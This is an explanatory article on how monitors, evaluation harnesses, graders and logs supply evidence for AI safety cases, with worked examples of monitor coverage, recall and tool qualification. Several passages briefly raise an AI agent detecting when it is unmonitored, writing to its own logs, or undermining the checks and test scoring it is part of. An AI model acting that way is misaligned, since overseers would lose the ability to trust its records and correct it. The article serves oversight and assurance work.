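# Documentation and Provenance of Monitors, Evaluation Harnesses and Logs in AI Safety Cases

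## What a safety case takes from harnesses, monitors and logs

A safety case is an organised set of reasons and evidence for considering a system safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The operator of a chemical plant might write one to show that staff can run a particular reactor at a particular site without unacceptable risk. For AI systems, much of the evidence comes from software that tests a model (evaluation harnesses), software that watches what it does (monitors), and the logs that both produce. Documenting these instruments means keeping records that let an outsider find out which instrument produced a result, what condition it was in at the time, and what happened to the result afterwards.

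The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and car makers, healthcare bodies and builders of high-rise housing have since adopted them too. Work on a safety case starts with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm and for the controls meant to prevent each one. A team analysing an AI coding agent might list "a user directs the agent to break into a hospital's network" as a hazard, with training the model to refuse and monitoring its commands as the controls.

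From there the developer builds the argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot carry out a network intrusion". Evidence is a test result, a data set or some other artefact that establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects them. Many engineers draw these parts as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Feakins and colleagues point out that the evidence boxes in this notation contain only references to data or results, not claims. A reader who wants to check the evidence therefore has to consult the test records outside the safety case.

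Researchers proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in 2024. In March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) offered a framework, and in October *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divided a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), warning that none of the three fully succeeded and that a complete case could easily run to hundreds of pages. Adoption took longer. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026 by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, still called safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company said it had introduced. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1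 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the September guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, but doubted that they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

These AI safety cases rely unusually heavily on test results, and Feakins and colleagues object to this. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, with testing as one step among many, whereas AI developers tend to argue that a model is safe because they looked for problems before release and found none. According to Lee and colleagues, this habit is hard to break because nobody designs a large model's abilities line by line, so developers discover them by testing after training. If a safety case rests mainly on a search that found no problems, the reader has to know how good the search was.

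### The instruments and their records

An evaluation harness is the software that runs a model on test tasks, records what happens and scores the result. For example, a harness might start up a practice computer network, have a model attack it and record whether the attack worked. The scaffold is the prompts, tools and control loop that turn a model into an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. A simple scaffold might pass the output of each command back to the model and prompt it for the next one.

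A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a run counts as a success. One example is a script that checks whether the agent has submitted a password hidden on the target machine. A monitor examines a model's activity and raises an alert when it finds signs of harm or a breach of instructions. The monitor assumed in Anthropic's sketches is a simple filter over all the model's outputs that cuts off a reply containing, say, instructions for making a weapon and flags it for analysis.

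A transcript records the inputs, reasoning where available, actions, tool results and final output of one agent run. For example, the transcript of a run in a practice network contains every command the agent typed, the network's replies and the agent's final message. A configuration record is a dated statement of every setting and version in force when an instrument produced its result, including entries such as "action limit: 100 per run".

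Provenance is the record of where a piece of evidence came from and how it has changed since. For example, a note might record that a table of scores came from the March 3 test and that an analyst deleted eleven duplicate rows on March 5. Chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. A signed log might show that the test team kept the transcripts until March 6, when an engineer copied them to an outside assessor's server. A single log entry often documents both provenance and chain of custody.

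### From a test run to a line in the safety case

An invented example shows how a developer arrives at a figure for a safety case. The developer wants to claim that its model cannot break into an ordinary company network. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument and give its standard structure. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the strategies by which someone could use the model to do harm. It then designs proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies either. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks, even after extra training to help it succeed. In this example, the red team builds 50 practice networks and gives the agent four attempts at each, for a total of 200 runs. The developer decides beforehand that a success rate below 5 per cent will support the claim.

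The configuration record should list the model version, scaffold, tasks and action limit, all of which the testers choose before the first run. Without this record, an outsider does not know what system the eventual figure describes. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task, and must therefore argue that its efforts compare well enough with those of a real attacker. Nobody can judge that argument without knowing which scaffold the red team used. The record should also include the date, because the same product name can refer to different models over time. Many AI products run on a model that another company maintains and, as Lee and colleagues note, may change without notice.

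The harness stores the transcripts of the agent's 200 attempts. Suppose 194 attempts fail. The agent may have lacked the skill in some, refused to try in others, and in others been unable to act because the practice network crashed first. Only failures from lack of skill support the claim. Anthropic's three sketches therefore share the precaution, among others, of reading the transcripts of failed tasks to make sure that the model really attempted them. An outsider needs the transcripts for the same purpose, along with a separate log of every run that the harness started. Comparing the number of transcripts with the number of logged runs can help the outsider spot a batch of runs that somebody deleted or quietly repeated.

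The grader marks each run. The developer should keep the grader's code or instructions, its version, and its verdict on every run. An assessor can then pick twenty transcripts at random, mark them by hand and see how often the grader was wrong. If the developer kept only the total, the assessor can't do this check, and a script that rejects a correct password because of a stray space will make the model look safer than it is. If the grader is a model, the record should name it. Anthropic says a safety case must address the threat that a model could undermine the checks it is used in, including the scoring of tests.

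A monitor scans the same transcripts for matters that the grader ignores, such as an attempt to reach machines outside the practice network. Suppose it raises no alert. That sounds reassuring, but suppose also that the monitor was down for part of the day and examined only 120 of the 200 runs. Its monitor coverage, the share of relevant activity that it actually examined, is then 60 per cent. In an earlier trial the testers had planted known violations in sample transcripts, and the monitor flagged nine out of ten. Its recall, the share of genuine problems among the activity examined that it flags, is therefore about 90 per cent. If violations are as common in the runs it missed as in the runs it saw, the monitor would on average catch

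0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54

or 54 per cent of them. A reader who sees only "no alerts" has no way to arrive at that number and may well assume something close to 100. To work it out, the reader needs a list of the runs that the monitor examined and the results of the trial with planted violations, along with the monitor's version and alert threshold. Where there were alerts, a record of what staff did about each belongs with them.

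Once a model is in public use, these records can have gaps for legitimate reasons. In one of Anthropic's sketches, privacy agreements sometimes prevent staff from reading the transcript behind an alert, so they have to end the session and ask the user how to proceed. An outsider who later counts the investigated alerts should be able to see which ones staff handled this way.

Next an analyst reduces the 200 verdicts to one figure. Six successes in 200 runs make 3 per cent. If 50 of the failures were crashes and the analyst excludes them, the rate is 6 in 150, or 4 per cent. If the six successes were spread across five of the 50 networks, the agent broke into 10 per cent of the networks at least once. All three calculations are correct, but the first two figures fall below the developer's 5 per cent threshold and the third is well above it. The third is arguably the most relevant to a claim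 that the model *cannot* break into a network. A reader given only the 3 per cent figure cannot tell that the analyst had a choice, so the record needs to include the script or spreadsheet that produces the figure from the verdicts, with a list of the excluded runs and the reason for each exclusion.

Finally, the safety case writer enters the 3 per cent in an evidence box beneath the claim. The box should identify the version of the test report, the configuration record and the place where the transcripts are stored, so that a reader can trace the figure back through every step. If the box contains only the figure and the developer trains the model further two weeks later, nothing in the safety case will show that the 3 per cent describes the earlier model. Feakins and colleagues insist for this kind of reason that a safety case must be maintained for as long as the system exists. Clymer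 and colleagues want auditors to keep checking during deployment whether the case still holds, and to withdraw certification when new evidence invalidates it.

### Suitability, operation and integrity

Someone who relies on the 3 per cent should ask three separate questions about the harness, the grader and the monitor behind it. Was the instrument suitable for the claim, was it set up and running as stated, and did its output reach the reader unchanged? Lee and colleagues define evidence as an artefact that establishes facts "that can be trusted and lead directly to a claim", which covers all three questions. Whether the facts lead to the claim depends on the instrument's suitability, while trust in them depends on how the instrument was running and what happened to its output later.

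Suitability concerns the design of the instrument. If fifty practice networks are far harder to break into than the networks of real companies, a low score means little, however carefully the testers worked. For a monitor, the relevant evidence is a trial on known cases. Anthropic's sketch of monitoring based on a model's internal workings includes a hypothetical trial in which the developers deliberately train models to misbehave, then check that the monitor's warning signs appear every time those models misbehave and stay absent when behaviour is harmless. Anthropic invented the results for the sketch, but a real safety case would have to report such a trial and identify the version of the monitor tested.

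A suitable instrument may not have been set up and running as stated on a given day. The monitor with 90 per cent recall was suitable, but it still missed 80 runs because it was down. An assessor can find such failures in configuration records and in logs generated while the instrument ran, but not in documents about its design.

Integrity concerns what happens to evidence after the instrument produces it. Someone may edit a transcript, by accident or to hide something, drop rows from a table, or paste an old figure into a new report. Provenance notes and the chain of custody can help reveal such changes. Storage matters too. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend write-once storage for agent transcripts, partly to prevent inadvertent edits, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Lee and colleagues would have a separate body, either a government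 office or an accredited third party, verify that evidence is authentic when it examines the safety case before approval. Confirming that a transcript is exactly the file the harness wrote would not show whether the test was sensible.

The distinction also helps in judging what outside assessors can do with their access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive: model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and conversations with the staff responsible. This access is a good basis for judging suitability, since an assessor can read the tasks and try out the monitor, but it is less useful for checking past operation. An assessor can't tell from a harness's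 source code in November which version and settings produced a figure in March, unless someone recorded them at the time.

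## Why an undocumented instrument weakens a safety argument

Losing a test record weakens the argument that a system is safe, even though it doesn't make the system more dangerous. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) lists the ways a software test can fail to support the claim based on it. The test cases may leave out some requirements, the testers may depart from the procedure, or the program that judges the results may be faulty. Testers may also run the wrong version of the system, or results may become corrupted between collection and analysis. A table of scores looks much the same whether or not any of these problems occurred, so a reader needs other evidence to rule them out.

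### The safety argument and the confidence argument

Hawkins and colleagues propose that engineers write two separate arguments. The safety argument covers only the system and its hazards. For a coding agent, it might include the claim that the agent cannot attack a hospital because a firewall blocks its outgoing traffic. The confidence argument gives reasons to believe the safety argument, for example that an engineer checked the firewall's settings on the morning of the test and saved a copy. Hawkins and colleagues say that when engineers mix the two, the document becomes long and rambling, material is added "just in case", and weak points are easy to overlook.

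Assurance claim points connect the two arguments. Each is a mark on the diagram of the safety argument, usually a small black rectangle on the line between two boxes, and shows that the step has its own confidence argument elsewhere. Engineers can mark inferences, context or evidence. In an argument that a model cannot break into an ordinary company network, the step from failure in 50 practice networks to failure in real ones is an inference. The red team's list of attack strategies is context, because the argument assumes that it is the right list. The test report with its 3 per cent success rate is evidence.

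The confidence argument has to show that each piece of evidence is trustworthy, meaning free from flaws, and appropriate to the claim. A configuration record, a monitor's uptime log and a chain of custody all help to show trustworthiness. To judge appropriateness, an assessor asks whether the practice networks resemble real ones. In both cases, Hawkins and colleagues want the writer to give positive grounds for belief, identify the remaining gaps in knowledge (which they call assurance deficits), and explain why those gaps are too small to matter.

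In their worked example, the safety argument for a hypothetical insulin pump cites the pump's design document as context, so one claim point requires reasons to believe that the document describes the real pump. The engineers might have cited an old version, the word processor might have corrupted the file, or a patient might have altered the pump. A configuration record for an AI test needs the same scrutiny. If the record lists the wrong scaffold, an otherwise sound safety argument may describe a system that nobody tested.

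*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) adopts the distinction for automated vehicles, under the names "risk arguments" and "confidence arguments", and Feakins and colleagues list confidence assessment as a characteristic feature of safety cases in older industries. Hawkins and colleagues report only preliminary experience that separation makes arguments shorter and clearer. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) holds that a special confidence argument is unnecessary, because confidence in the conclusion follows automatically if a reader has justified confidence in every premise, piece of evidence and inference. This disagreement is about where to put the justification. Under either scheme, an engineer who does not know which model version produced a test result cannot justify confidence in that result.

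### A missing record as a defeater

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, or to doubt that the evidence supports it. A transcript in which the agent breaks into a company's network would be the first kind, a reason to think the claim of inability is false. A missing configuration record is the second kind. If nobody wrote down which model produced the 3 per cent figure, the test gives the reader no reason to think the current model is unable to break into a network, though that may still be true.

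*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes defeaters as a qualitative assessment tool that experts use to look for weak points by attacking particular claims and pieces of evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds defeaters to fragments of a hypothetical safety case claiming that an AI system poses no risk of harm from novel cyberattacks. It acknowledges that the presence of these defeaters shows the argument to be incomplete. A safety case with missing records is also incomplete.

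Hawkins and colleagues call assurance deficits "blind spots", because the missing evidence could turn out either way. Their example is a program that engineers have never analysed for infinite loops. Anyone who claims that the program always returns an answer should ask how likely such an analysis would be to find a loop. For a lost monitor log, the corresponding question is how often monitors of that kind go down or skip runs. The answer may be reassuring, but it may be less so if the developer has complete logs for every other test, because the developer then needs to explain why this one is missing.

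*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a preprint on how evidence should inform decisions to deploy AI systems, turns the same idea into a rule. It labels each important claim as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. A claim is unresolved when crucial evidence about it is inadequate, and Srivastava stresses that unresolved does not mean safe. If the claim concerns a severe or irreversible harm, the developer may not deploy the system without restrictions until the claim is supported, so a missing record can limit or delay deployment.

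### What a silent monitor is worth

An example can quantify the loss of support. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that one run in a batch was bad, meaning that the agent committed a serious violation, and an 80 per cent chance that none was. A monitor with coverage c, recall r and no false alarms flagged nothing in the batch.

If there was a bad run, the monitor had to examine it and then flag it, which happens with probability c × r. The chance of silence given one bad run is therefore 1 − cr. If there was no bad run, silence was certain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

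P(bad run, given silence) = 0.2 × (1 − cr) / [0.2 × (1 − cr) + 0.8]

With a recall of 0.95 and full coverage, the chance that the monitor raises no alert despite a bad run is 0.05, and the formula gives a remaining risk of 0.010 / 0.810, or about 1.2 per cent. If the monitor examined only 60 per cent of the runs, that chance rises to 0.43 and the remaining risk to 0.086 / 0.886, or about 9.7 per cent. The risk is about eight times higher in the second case, although the monitor, its recall and the absence of alerts are the same.

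A reader who doesn't know the monitor's coverage cannot choose between these figures. If the reader will tolerate at most a 5 per cent chance of an undetected violation, the monitor must have examined at least 83 per cent of the runs, and without a log nobody can tell whether it did. A reader who guesses that full coverage and 60 per cent coverage are equally likely gets 5.7 per cent, but that figure depends as much on the guess as on the monitor.

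The defeater can be expressed numerically. As coverage falls towards zero, the probability of a bad run rises back towards 20 per cent, the reader's estimate before anyone switched on the monitor, but no higher.

The formula uses only the product of coverage and recall, so losing the results of the trial that measured recall weakens the argument as much as losing the uptime log. The formula also assumes that the monitor was as likely to examine a bad run as any other. This assumption fails if the monitor tends to drop out under heavy load and the riskiest tasks create the heaviest load, or if the agent can tell when it is not being monitored. A list of the runs examined is therefore more useful than a bare percentage, because it shows which kinds of run the monitor missed. A second monitor helps only to the extent that it does not miss the same runs.

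### The monitor as a feedback path

The calculation assumes that a monitor exists and that its alerts reach someone who can act on them. Hazard analysis has to establish both first. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety-critical engineering, treats a system as a set of controllers and the processes they control. Controllers issue control actions and receive feedback. If an oversight team supervises a coding agent, the team is the controller, a command that stops the agent is a control action, and the monitor's alerts are feedback.

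*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in four steps. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them, then draw the control structure. Next they ask, for each control action, what would happen if a controller failed to give it, gave it needlessly, gave it at the wrong time or kept it up for the wrong length of time. Finally, they trace how each of these errors could come about. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) includes missing feedback loops and a controller's inaccurate model of the process it controls among the causes analysts should consider.

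If a broken monitor leaves the alert queue empty, the oversight team may conclude that the agent is behaving and fail to stop it. The analyst's diagram has the same arrow from the agent to the team whether or not the monitor works. That arrow represents a claim that signals reach the team, and a safety case has to support the claim with records from the monitor in operation.

Researchers have already applied STPA to AI several times. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in which Simon Mylius found that STPA can identify causes of harm that less structured methods may miss. They add a set of AI-specific prompts for analysts and try them out on an imagined intelligence agency whose AI agents monitor chats. They cover only a simple arrangement in which a human controller supervises a process that contains an AI, and they caution that no hazard analysis method can guarantee finding every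 hazard.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the application closest to a frontier AI company's own work. It analyses a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. In one scenario, the oversight team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. The team's decision procedure may be too slow, or the warning may be generated but then get delayed in a queue or lost on the way. The stop command can come too late even if every component works as its designers intended. A monitor with perfect coverage and recall does not rule this out, so the reader also needs timestamps showing when the agent acted, when the alert arrived and when the team responded.

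Carlucci and colleagues assumed a company with extensive logging, automated monitoring and human audits of a minority of cases. Wherever their analysis depended on a control that outsiders could not verify, they treated that dependence as something the company would have to disclose. They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method to examine how controls might decay through ordinary use. They note that monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI takes place after a session ends, so a risk score may reach the human reviewer after the agent's code has gone into the codebase. Over months, staff may also delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while the number of changes awaiting review keeps growing.

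These are hypotheses about how controls could fail. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and say that other analysts would plausibly identify different hazards. They recommend that companies report measurements such as monitoring coverage and the time from alert to intervention, publishing summaries and giving an auditor the full data in confidence. A developer can report these measurements only if it has logged them.

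### When evidence lapses after a change

Replacing the model is one of the problems that Carlucci and colleagues describe. The agent's behaviour changes suddenly, but the monitor's settings still suit the old model. Suppose that recall falls from 95 per cent on the old model to 50 per cent on the new one. Even with full coverage, a run that raises no alarm then has an 11 per cent chance of being bad, rather than the 1.2 per cent stated in the safety case. Nobody has tampered with the old trial report and its numbers are still correct, but it no longer describes the system in use.

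Safety engineers knew about this difficulty long before language models. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* warns that seemingly innocuous changes, such as a small change in how operators behave, can undermine a safety case, and that the parts of a safety argument depend on one another, so a change to one affects others. Yet Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) point out in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* that much of the guidance on safety cases concerns the design stage. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a later variant of the assurance claim point, called the operational claim point, where engineers argue that a case remains valid while the system is running.

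Srivastava proposes a more mechanical answer, the Evidence Validity Register. For each piece of evidence, the register lists the claim it supports, the test behind it, its date and its owner. It also contains configuration pins, which identify the exact model, prompts, tools, permissions, data, controls and monitoring settings in force during the test. Each entry has a review deadline and may have a hard expiry date, after which it can no longer support any claim. Permission to operate the system may not outlast the hard expiry of any evidence it depends on.

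The developer also declares which components each piece of evidence depends on, and whether the dependency is critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, a table determines what happens to the evidence. These are the default settings, which Srivastava calls illustrative:

| Dependency on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
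| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"No effect" means staff only record the change. "Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" may support the existing permission until a stated deadline, but the developer cannot use it for new decisions until someone has repeated the test. Evidence marked "invalid" cannot support any claim, and a claim that relied on it becomes unresolved again.

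A trial of the monitor's recall would depend critically on the model. After a minor model update, the developer would have to repeat the trial, though the system could keep running under its existing permission in the meantime. A major update would invalidate the trial at once. A test of whether the firewall blocks outgoing traffic might not depend on the model at all, in which case it would remain valid after both updates. The scheme is attractive because it spares the developer from rerunning every test after each change without letting them keep citing all the old results. If the developer has declared no dependencies for a piece of evidence, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest, so poor records create extra work.

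Srivastava admits that the register does not model the accumulation of many small patches, each of which might leave most evidence untouched. A developer who wants to avoid a retest could call a critical dependency peripheral, so an assessor has to check the declarations as well as the dates. The table also works only for changes that somebody notices. Lee and colleagues raise the possibility that an outside supplier updates the underlying model without notice. The pins would then still name the old version, and no retest would follow. Srivastava has tried the table only on an invented system and states that nobody has validated the register empirically. The register is better read as a precise statement of what a developer would need to record than as a proven procedure.

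### Records of records, and weak tests

A sceptic may object that this kind of checking never ends. An uptime log is supposed to be evidence that the monitor was running, but the log's accuracy also needs evidence, and that evidence needs its own record. Safety cases in some older industries did become paperwork exercises, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists this among the weaknesses of current practice.

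Hawkins and colleagues accept in their 2011 paper that engineers could go on generating evidence forever. They propose stopping when the cost of closing a gap is out of proportion to the risk it carries. Engineers estimate how likely the missing evidence is to count against the claim, and how much of the safety argument would fail if the claim did. In the insulin pump example, nobody audits the word processor because there are no field reports of it corrupting documents, and tests of the finished pump would reveal a serious error in the design document anyway.

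The silent monitor example shows why further checking soon adds less. A reader who could only guess at the monitor's coverage was left with a 5.7 per cent chance of a bad run. If that reader instead has a log showing full coverage, with a 5 per cent chance that the log is wrong and the true coverage was 60 per cent, the chance of a bad run falls to 1.7 per cent. Proving beyond doubt that the log is correct would reduce it to 1.2 per cent. The log lowers the chance by four percentage points and the proof by only another half point, so in most cases a developer could reasonably provide the log without the proof.

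This reply holds only if errors in the log are unrelated to bad runs. If the agent under test can write to the log, or an employee under pressure to release the model can edit it, the log is most likely to be wrong when something has gone wrong. A further check is then worth much more. Engineers can therefore stop adding checks at some point, but they have to judge where, and they need more checks when an agent or employee has both the means and a motive to alter the log.

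The other objection is that good records cannot make up for a weak test. This is correct, since recording every setting of the practice networks does not make them resemble real ones. Srivastava concedes the point about his own method: "The rules check a record, not the world". Hawkins and colleagues observe that it is generally easier to argue for the integrity of evidence than for its appropriateness, so a developer could be tempted to fill a safety case with hashes, signatures and version numbers without showing that the evidence is appropriate. Their pattern for a confidence argument includes both integrity and appropriateness so that the writer has to address each.

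Records make it much harder to pass off a weak test as a strong one. In Srivastava's invented example, testers try 25 times to make a customer service agent issue a refund above the permitted limit, and every attempt fails. Because the record gives the number of attempts, a reader can see that the evidence is weaker than "no unauthorised refunds in testing" would suggest. Zero successes in 25 attempts is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with a true success rate as high as 13.7 per cent. The testers had set the maximum acceptable success rate at 10 per cent beforehand, so the claim stays unresolved. After a fix, a reviewer from outside the team that built the agent makes 60 attempts without success, which lowers the upper bound to 6 per cent, within the acceptable range. Meeting a maximum of 0.1 per cent would take 2,995 attempts without a success.

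The same goes for monitors. If the reader starts with a 20 per cent chance that a run is bad, and a monitor examines every run but detects only a fifth of violations, the chance is still 16.7 per cent when the monitor raises no alarm. Complete records do not improve the monitor, but they let the reader calculate how little the absence of an alarm reduces that chance.

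## What older safety-critical fields demand of their test tools and records

Engineers who build cars, aircraft and industrial control systems also test their products with software, and their standards require evidence about the test software itself. Tool qualification is documented proof that engineers can trust a tool for a stated use in building or testing a safety-critical system. Aviation has had rules for it since at least 1992. Laboratories, drug makers and forensic examiners have comparable rules for their instruments and records. The long use of such rules shows that experienced people in several industries found them worth the effort, but it doesn't prove that the rules prevent accidents.

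### Tool qualification in cars, industry and aviation

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers tools in its part 8. An engineer starts by writing down what the tool does in the project, because the classification depends on the specific use, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* points out. The engineer then gives the tool two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor let one go unnoticed, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is a rating of how likely it is that something or somebody would prevent or catch the malfunction. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* defines TD1 as a high degree of confidence in this, TD2 as a medium degree, and TD3 as every other case. Together the ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL):

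| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Tools at tool confidence levels 2 and 3 (TCL2 and TCL3) need qualification, while those at TCL1 do not. The numbering is easy to misread because the lowest number marks the highest confidence. Siemens describes TCL1 as high confidence and TCL3 as low.

The testing and certification company UL (2024) lists four ways to qualify a tool: testing it against its requirements, pointing to a long history of successful use, showing that its makers followed a safety standard, and reviewing how they developed it. How strongly ISO 26262 recommends each method depends on the TCL and on the automotive safety integrity level, which runs from A to D (the most serious hazards). For a TCL3 tool at level D, it recommends testing and development to a safety standard more strongly than the other two. A history of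 use counts only if the earlier uses were comparable and somebody kept systematic records of the tool's malfunctions.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts tools by their possible effect on the product. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the running software. A T2 tool tests or verifies the software, so it can miss a defect but cannot create one. The output of a T3 tool, such as a compiler, goes into the running software. AbsInt, which makes software analysis tools, explains that T2 and T3 tools need a specification of their behaviour and any constraints on their use. T3 tools also need evidence that they meet the specification, and engineers have to show this again for each new version.

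An AI evaluation harness fits T2. But developers sometimes reuse a grader in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its scores. The grader's mistakes then shape the model, so T3 becomes the closer match. To know which requirements apply, a developer needs a record of everything the grader was used for.

In aviation, the governing document for tools is DO-330. FAS, the Forum for Aeronautical Software, explains that a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. The manufacturer can choose to check the output every time or to prove the tool beforehand. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification* lists three criteria. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software. Criterion 2 covers verification tools whose results the manufacturer uses to justify cutting back some other check or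 development process. Criterion 3 covers tools that could merely fail to detect an error. The criterion and the software level, from A for the most critical software to D, give the tool qualification level (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

| Tool criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
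| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A situation like criterion 2 arises in AI when a developer decides that staff no longer need to read the transcripts because its automated grader reports few successes. The grader has not changed, but more of the safety argument now depends on it, so the aviation rules would require more evidence for it at levels A and B.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-330 as one way, though not the only way, to meet its rules. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA tells manufacturers to analyse the impact of any change to a previously qualified tool or its operating environment. It also expects them to provide tool qualification data on request. For an evaluation harness, a new version of a software library would count as such a change even if the harness's own code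 had not changed.

### Classifying a harness and a model-based grader

The hypothetical test with 200 runs against 50 practice networks shows how the ISO 26262 scheme would apply to AI instruments. The harness adds no code to the model, but it could hide a dangerous ability, for example by recording an attack as failed when the network had crashed. Its tool impact level is therefore TI2.

The harness's detection rating depends on the checks around it. Suppose that before each batch the testers run a scripted attack known to succeed on every network, and that the harness logs each network's state throughout. These checks would almost certainly reveal a crash, which justifies TD1 for that malfunction. But suppose the harness also has a bug that stops the agent after 50 actions instead of the stated 100. A scripted attack that needs only ten actions would not expose the bug. If nothing else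 would, this malfunction is rated TD3, and the harness ends up at TCL3. Adding a scripted attack that needs 95 actions could bring it back to TCL1. The exercise is useful mainly because it makes the testers list the possible malfunctions and find a check for each.

Suppose that a language model grades the runs. Its impact is also TI2, since it could mark a successful attack as a failure. In the example it marked 194 of the 200 runs as failures. If six of these were successes, the true success rate would be 12 in 200, or 6 per cent, above the developer's threshold of 5 per cent. An assessor who re-marks 20 of the 194 at random, without making mistakes, has only a 48 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six. That hardly amounts to high or even medium confidence, so TD3 and TCL3 are the prudent ratings. Re-marking 76 would raise the chance to 95 per cent and might justify TD1.

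At TCL3 the developer must qualify the grader. AI has no equivalent of the automotive integrity levels, but a claim about cyberattacks would plausibly belong near the top of any such scale. The developer would find it difficult to show that a language model was built to a functional safety standard, so they would have to rely mostly on testing. They would need a written specification of what counts as a success, a set of transcripts with known correct verdicts, and the grader's result on each. The set should include awkward cases, such as a transcript that breaks off halfway or one in which the agent wrongly claims to have succeeded. The qualification report should name the exact model and instructions tested.

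The set also has to be large. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the grader misses fewer than 1 per cent of real successes, the developer needs 299 of them, all marked correctly. If an agent succeeded only six times, the testers would have to get the rest from human attackers or stronger agents, whose transcripts may differ from those the grader will mark.

FAS states that, under the aviation rules, tools used to develop or verify a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 also need qualification if nobody checks their output. A grader that replaces human reading at software level A or B would be at TQL-4. If another model wrote the correct verdicts for that grader and nobody checked them, that model would need its own evidence.

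A monitor that runs while the public uses the model acts as a safety control. Car makers would treat a comparable control as part of the vehicle rather than as a tool, so tool qualification alone would not be enough to justify trusting the monitor.

### Calibration, trustworthy records and custody

Calibration means comparing an instrument's readings with a known reference and recording the difference. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, also requires metrological traceability. This means that an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations links a measurement to an accepted reference, with the uncertainty stated at each step. For example, a workshop might check its calliper against steel blocks. A calibration laboratory measured those blocks against its own, and a national institute measured the laboratory's blocks against the definition of the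 metre. The laboratory keeps a file on each instrument with its software version, calibration results, next calibration date, faults and repairs.

The closest AI equivalent to a calibration certificate is the report of a monitor's trial on planted violations. It should give the monitor's version, the measured recall with its uncertainty, and a date for the next trial. If a monitor flags nine out of ten planted violations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true recall is about 56 to 99.7 per cent. If it flags 90 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 82 to 95 per cent.

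When a laboratory finds that an instrument is faulty, its staff must also consider whether the fault affected results they have already issued. An AI developer could do this only with a list of every figure that each version of a grader had produced. If the developer discovered a bug in April, it could then identify the safety cases that had relied on the grader in January.

Medicines regulators judge records by five principles known as ALCOA, after their initials. Each has a counterpart in AI testing:

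| Principle | What it requires | Corresponding AI record |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies who or what made each entry | Log entries that name the person, agent or process responsible |
| Legible | A reader can open and understand it for as long as it matters | Transcripts in a documented format, with all codes explained |
| Contemporaneous | Staff or instruments make it when the work happens | A configuration record that the harness writes at the start of the run |
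| Original | The first record, or a verified copy, survives | The full transcript, kept alongside any summary |
| Accurate | It is correct, and corrections remain visible | The grader's verdict, with the old verdict kept after any change |

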